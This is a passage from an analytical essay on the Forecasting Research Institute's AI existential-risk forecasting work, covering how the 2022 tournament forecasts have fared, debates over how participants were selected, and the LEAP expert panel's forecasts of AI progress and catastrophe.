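The evidence for a difference of worldview is weaker because it rests on FRI's reading of the discussions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned participants started from what had happened to less intelligent species when humans arrived, and were more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. A commenter objected that this counts as a worldview only if the concerned participants reason the same way about other subjects, and that otherwise it might be special pleading for an idea they were attached to. Another suggested that anyone who forecasts a break with the past has to supply a theory, while people who expect continuity can cite the historical record. Karger hoped to ask in later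 work how close the world came to nuclear disaster during the Cold War, which would be a better test because the answers would not depend on anyone's opinion of AI.

### How much the sceptics' steadiness proves

The follow-up cannot separate the effect of the arguments from that of the news about GPT-4. FRI did not randomly assign some people to 80 hours and others to ten, and it had no comparison group that followed the news without debating anyone. The follow-up also did not test whether people were less willing to change their views because they had stated them publicly, since talking to an opponent on a video call is hardly more anonymous than posting in a thread.

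The most contested issue was the choice of participants. One commenter, a superforecaster who had taken part in the original tournament, argued that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that supporters of such an argument should trust it less if careful people spend many hours on it and remain unconvinced. The commenter said this counted against estimates as high as the concerned group's, but didn't claim that it made 1 in 1,000 the right estimate.

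A concerned participant replied that FRI had picked these people because they confidently disagreed. Failing to convince them is very different evidence from failing to convince superforecasters chosen at random. Another critic said that the superforecasters had earned their reputation on geopolitical questions that resolved within months, and that several concerned participants had records as good or better.

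An invented example shows how much selection could matter. Suppose a bad argument would leave any panel unmoved 95% of the time, while a good one would leave an ordinary panel unmoved 30% of the time and a panel of committed sceptics unmoved 80% of the time. Seeing no movement should then cut the odds that the argument is good by about two-thirds if the panel is ordinary, but by only about a sixth if it is made up of committed sceptics.

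One of the two domain experts among the sceptics took a middle position, arguing that selection explains why the sceptics started low, but that their estimates could still have risen by a few points if the debate had exposed holes in their early thinking. That seems right, and it applies equally to the concerned participants, who also heard the best opposing arguments and mostly kept their views. So anyone who counts the sceptics' steadiness as evidence against the arguments for high risk should also count the concerned group's steadiness as evidence against the arguments for low risk.

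The superforecaster then conceded having overstated the point and argued instead from the two studies together. The tournament's thin debate had not persuaded a fairly ordinary group of superforecasters, and the follow-up's thorough debate had not persuaded a more sceptical group. On this view, a thorough debate probably would not have persuaded ordinary superforecasters either. This is the best argument for treating the failed persuasion as a robust finding, but it assumes that people who start at 0.5% or 2% are as hard to persuade as people who start at 0.1%. FRI could test this by choosing superforecasters at random, giving half of them eight weeks of moderated calls, and asking the other half only for forecasts at the start and the end.

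## How the 2022 forecasts have fared and how later panels were built

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and in September of that year the Forecasting Research Institute published a study of how accurate the forecasts had been. The questions covered AI progress, renewable energy, carbon capture, bioweapons and nuclear weapons. In a summary called *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute gave these as the probabilities that each group had put on four AI results that occurred:

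| Test | What it involves | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition problems for secondary-school students | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from law to medicine | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | Reading comprehension on long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | Gold-level performance, by July 2025, in the main world contest for school students | 2.3% | 8.6% |

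The average was 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for experts, so both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters more than experts. AI has since advanced well beyond school competitions in mathematics, and language models can now solve important open problems, as de Neufville noted in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026).

### How much four AI questions can show

The four results were not independent of each other. Large language models improved faster than most participants expected, and that probably raised the scores on all four tests. If the results had been independent, the chance of getting all of them would have been about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 on the experts', which would favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. In the extreme case, where a single development decides all four results, the chance of getting them all is the chance of the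 least likely one, which was 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. That favours the experts' view by less than 4 to 1, which is probably nearer the truth. The 38 questions also included other indicators of AI progress, so these four tests are only part of the record on AI.

The experts forecast climate technology less accurately than the superforecasters did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Plants that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts had also expected faster progress in AI than the superforecasters did, and there their forecasts were less wrong. Their better AI forecasts may therefore partly reflect a habit of expecting fast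 change in their own field.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters could not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Their success is little evidence of how well they would forecast extinction, because the no-change rule would give any unprecedented disaster a probability of zero.

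The groups' median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, which supports FRI's choice to report medians. The medians may have beaten the no-change rule slightly, but they did not beat the trend rule. Taking the median also cancels only errors that differ from person to person, so when most people err in the same direction, as they did on AI, the median does too.

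FRI also found that the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk were all close to zero. With only 38 resolved questions, and only some of them about AI, the study could easily have missed a modest link. Still, the result removes one possible argument for the 0.38%, that the most accurate forecasters also give the lowest risks. The participants who were best at predicting other people's answers did give lower risks, but that is a different skill from predicting outcomes.

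### Whether faster AI means a higher risk of extinction

Underestimating AI progress is not the same as underestimating extinction risk. Someone might be surprised by how fast AI improves and still think it would struggle to kill everyone. FRI's survey after the tournament gives a way to check, because it asked people to assume that advanced AI would arrive by 2070 and then estimate the risk again. Hadshar reported these medians:

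| Chance of human extinction | Superforecasters (78) | Domain experts (21 to 23) |
|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100, with no assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| By 2100, if transformative AI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| By 2200, if transformative AI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

AGI here meant cheap AI systems that could fully replace human labour, or that changed the world as profoundly. Transformative AI meant a year in which world output was more than 15% above its previous peak. The first row comes from the tournament and uses its extinction threshold of 5,000 survivors, while the survey did not define extinction.

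When asked to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, the 78 superforecasters who answered the survey raised their median estimate from 0.225%, which was already below the headline 0.38%, to 1%. That was still lower than the surveyed experts' 2% and the full expert group's 3%, even though the experts' estimates did not assume that advanced AI would arrive at all.

The assumption may be too mild, though. AGI arriving in 2030 would satisfy it, but so would AGI arriving in 2069, which would leave 31 years for a disaster before 2100 instead of 70. Moving the deadline to 2200 tripled the superforecasters' estimate, which suggests that they would also have given an estimate above 1% if the survey had specified a much earlier arrival.

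These figures also bear on McCluskey's guess that about half of the disagreement was about how powerful AI would become. The experts' estimate was about nine times the superforecasters' without any assumption, six times if both groups assumed AGI, and three times if both assumed transformative AI. On a logarithmic scale, assuming AGI removes about a fifth of the gap, and assuming transformative AI removes half of it. With so few experts, the difference between a fifth and a half could easily be noise, but a substantial disagreement remains either way.

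A later FRI study of economists and other forecasters found something similar. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues attributed the experts' disagreement mainly to different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less to beliefs about how soon it would arrive.

The poor AI forecasts also weaken the case for trusting superforecasters, whose record is the main reason to prefer their estimate to the experts'. A reader who now trusts them less might move further from 0.38% than the conditional forecasts suggest. But four test results cannot show whether superforecasters are also wrong about how hard it would be to kill the last few thousand people.

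### The questions that resolve in 2030

The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by nine to one, but a no would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91. The question can therefore provide strong evidence against the low forecasts but only weak evidence for them.

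Other forecasts concern the date of the first publicly known advanced AI, American spending on computer research and development, the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and the share of the American economy that comes from software and information services. These are more useful than benchmark scores for testing the superforecasters' view of AI because they measure its effects outside the laboratory. FRI also plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about extinction.

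### Interviews to find better questions

FRI had a separate project on finding cruxes, the kind of question McCluskey thought the tournament should have concentrated on. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. The interviewers asked each person to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then to name events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change that estimate. The method is called a conditional tree because later events could depend on earlier ones.

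The researchers wrote 75 forecasting questions based on the answers. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how likely they would consider extinction if the event did or didn't happen. The researchers ranked the questions by how much the outcome was expected to change the extinction forecast. A question ranks low if the event would change forecasts a lot but almost certainly won't happen, or if it is likely but would change nobody's forecast.

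They compared 13 of the new questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites, and nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions resolving by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative. One of the best was whether, by 2030, AI systems would seriously restrict people's rights in some country, for example by keeping at least 5% of adult citizens from voting in a national election.

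The superforecasters were most interested in concrete harms, while the experts also cared about whether researchers had managed to align AI with human intentions. That may help explain why the two sides talked past each other in the tournament. But eight people did most of the rating, often very quickly. Nearly all the experts were also worried about AI, while the superforecasters were sceptical. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledged that they therefore could not separate the effect of being worried from the effect of being an expert.

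This project began in May 2022, a month before the tournament, so FRI cannot have designed it in response to the tournament's results. In another small study, METR (2025) worked with FRI to ask eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how much AI might speed up its own development.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

FRI's largest AI project since the tournament is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has surveyed the same people about once a month since June 2025 and is due to run for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how FRI built the panel and what the first three surveys found.

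FRI drew up lists of people whom policymakers might consult and invited them, whereas for the tournament it had relied on applicants. The lists included highly cited computer scientists, economists who study AI, employees of AI companies, and staff of policy institutes. At least one of the first three surveys was completed by 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists, and 119 policy specialists. Sixty of the 67 invited superforecasters also took part, as did 1,400 members of the public.

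If the 339 answers came from a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the median would cover only about the middle ninth of the ranked answers, compared with the middle third for the tournament's 32 AI specialists.

LEAP's panel is not a random sample either. FRI's full lists had 4,013 names, and 280 of the participants came from them. If everyone on the lists received an invitation, about 7% took part, from 3.5% in industry to 11% in policy. The overall rate is lower than the 17% response rate that weakens the 2022 survey of AI researchers.

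Murphy and colleagues could compare the respondents with everyone they had invited. In the first survey, 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, twice the share among those invited, and only 8% worked at a leading AI laboratory, compared with 18% of those invited. FRI corrects for this by giving underrepresented groups more weight and overrepresented groups less, which barely changed the results.

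This improves on the tournament, where nobody could say how the volunteers differed from their field. But weighting cannot correct for differences that FRI did not measure. If worried economists are more likely to reply than other economists of the same age and experience, the weighted panel will still be more worried than the field. Weighting had little effect in the first three surveys, but those covered AI progress, science and adoption, and the effect could be larger for forecasts of catastrophe.

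#### Dropout and workload

Each LEAP survey has five or six questions, far fewer than the tournament had. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey and the median superforecaster spent 90. The experts' time works out to seven to nine minutes per question, well below the tournament's average of up to 50. Because LEAP has no team debates, it cannot test whether experts and superforecasters would persuade each other under better conditions.

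FRI pays experts $2,000 and superforecasters $1,000 for a full year of surveys, plus prizes for accurate forecasts and good explanations. An expert who takes the median time to complete the surveys earns about $227 an hour. This pay may help to keep the kind of people who dropped out of the tournament.

Murphy and colleagues report that the number of experts completing a survey fell 23% between the first and second waves, then 4% between the second and third. The first figure looks too high, because LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports 277 expert respondents. A 23% fall would mean that about 360 experts had answered the first survey, but only 339 answered at least one of the three.

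Later retention was better than that start suggests. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reports that 264 experts and superforecasters completed both the first survey and the eighth, nine months later. That is at least 66% of those who could have done so, about the same share as finished the four-month tournament. At most 60 of the 264 were superforecasters, so at least 204 were experts. That is at least 60% of the original experts, compared with the 49% of experts who finished the tournament.

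The eighth survey also shows why following the same people matters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that repeated surveys of one panel may help separate real changes of mind from noise. FRI repeated a question about AI's impact by 2040 and compared the answers of people who had taken both surveys, so dropout alone could not produce the change. On the question's scale, 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between them without any organised debate.

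#### Whether LEAP was a response to the tournament

To explain why they created LEAP, Murphy and colleagues listed weaknesses of earlier surveys of AI researchers and the public, including unrepresentative samples, vague questions, no repeat surveys and little reward for accuracy. They did not discuss the tournament there or give its problems as a reason. Karger, Rosenberg and Tetlock worked on both projects, so the tournament's lessons may well have influenced them, but that is a guess.

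They did list one weakness that the tournament shares, which is that long-run forecasts are hard to check. They propose finding out who is most accurate in the short run and looking at what those people expect in the long run. The tournament's data have so far shown no link between short-run accuracy and long-run expectations, but LEAP will have many more AI questions on which to look for one.

### What the panel expects from AI

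In LEAP's first three surveys, experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, with superforecasters expecting slightly less progress. By spring 2026, that difference had disappeared on some questions. The median forecast in both groups was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. Superforecasters also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than experts did.

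The panel may still be underestimating AI. Both groups expected that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete tasks of up to about three and a half hours at this reliability. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR reported a result of three hours and six minutes.

These forecasts make the 2022 question about AGI by 2070 look less hypothetical. A superforecaster who held both of the group's medians, 0.225% overall and 1% given AGI by 2070, could have put the chance of AGI by 2070 at no more than 22.5%. The median LEAP expert's answers imply about a 60% chance by 2065, and superforecasters expect it slightly sooner. Combining that 60% with the 2022 figure of 1% would give a risk of about 0.6%, plus any risk if AGI comes later. This is only a rough estimate, because LEAP's definition of AGI leaves out physical work and so is easier to meet.

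LEAP first published forecasts of an AI catastrophe after its ninth survey, in May and June 2026. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute gave the experts' medians for two scenarios. In 2030, AI is only a capable assistant if progress is slow, but can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks if progress is rapid. A catastrophe again meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

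| Forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In their forecasts for 2100, LEAP's experts were less worried under the rapid scenario than the tournament's AI experts, who had not been asked to assume rapid progress. Under the slow scenario, their forecasts nearly matched those of the tournament's superforecasters. This supports the suspicion that the tournament recruited unusually worried experts, though the surveys were almost four years apart and many of LEAP's experts are economists or policy specialists.

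A rough estimate of the overall risk falls between those of the tournament's two groups. In LEAP's first survey, the average expert gave a 28% chance to slow progress and 23% to rapid progress. If the risk under moderate progress lies between the other two, the overall risk of catastrophe by 2100 is between 4% and 8%. These scenario probabilities are unreliable as weights, because the experts were asked to predict which scenario the panel itself would choose in 2030. FRI also revised its report and its post *Introducing LEAP* (2025) after readers pointed out an error in how it had presented the question.

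The tenth survey, in June and July 2026, covered AI's benefits. In *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 with rapid progress and 85 with slow progress. So the experts who gave a 10% chance of catastrophe in the rapid scenario still thought rapid progress would probably be good for people's health.

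The ninth survey's published results include no extinction estimate, so they don't update the tournament's figures of 0.38% and 3%. They also include no superforecaster median for catastrophe. The superforecasters gave a 70% chance, compared with the experts' 62%, that AI would cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. They are evidently no longer less worried than the experts about AI accidents in general, but a disaster that kills 50 people is far smaller than one that kills 800 million.
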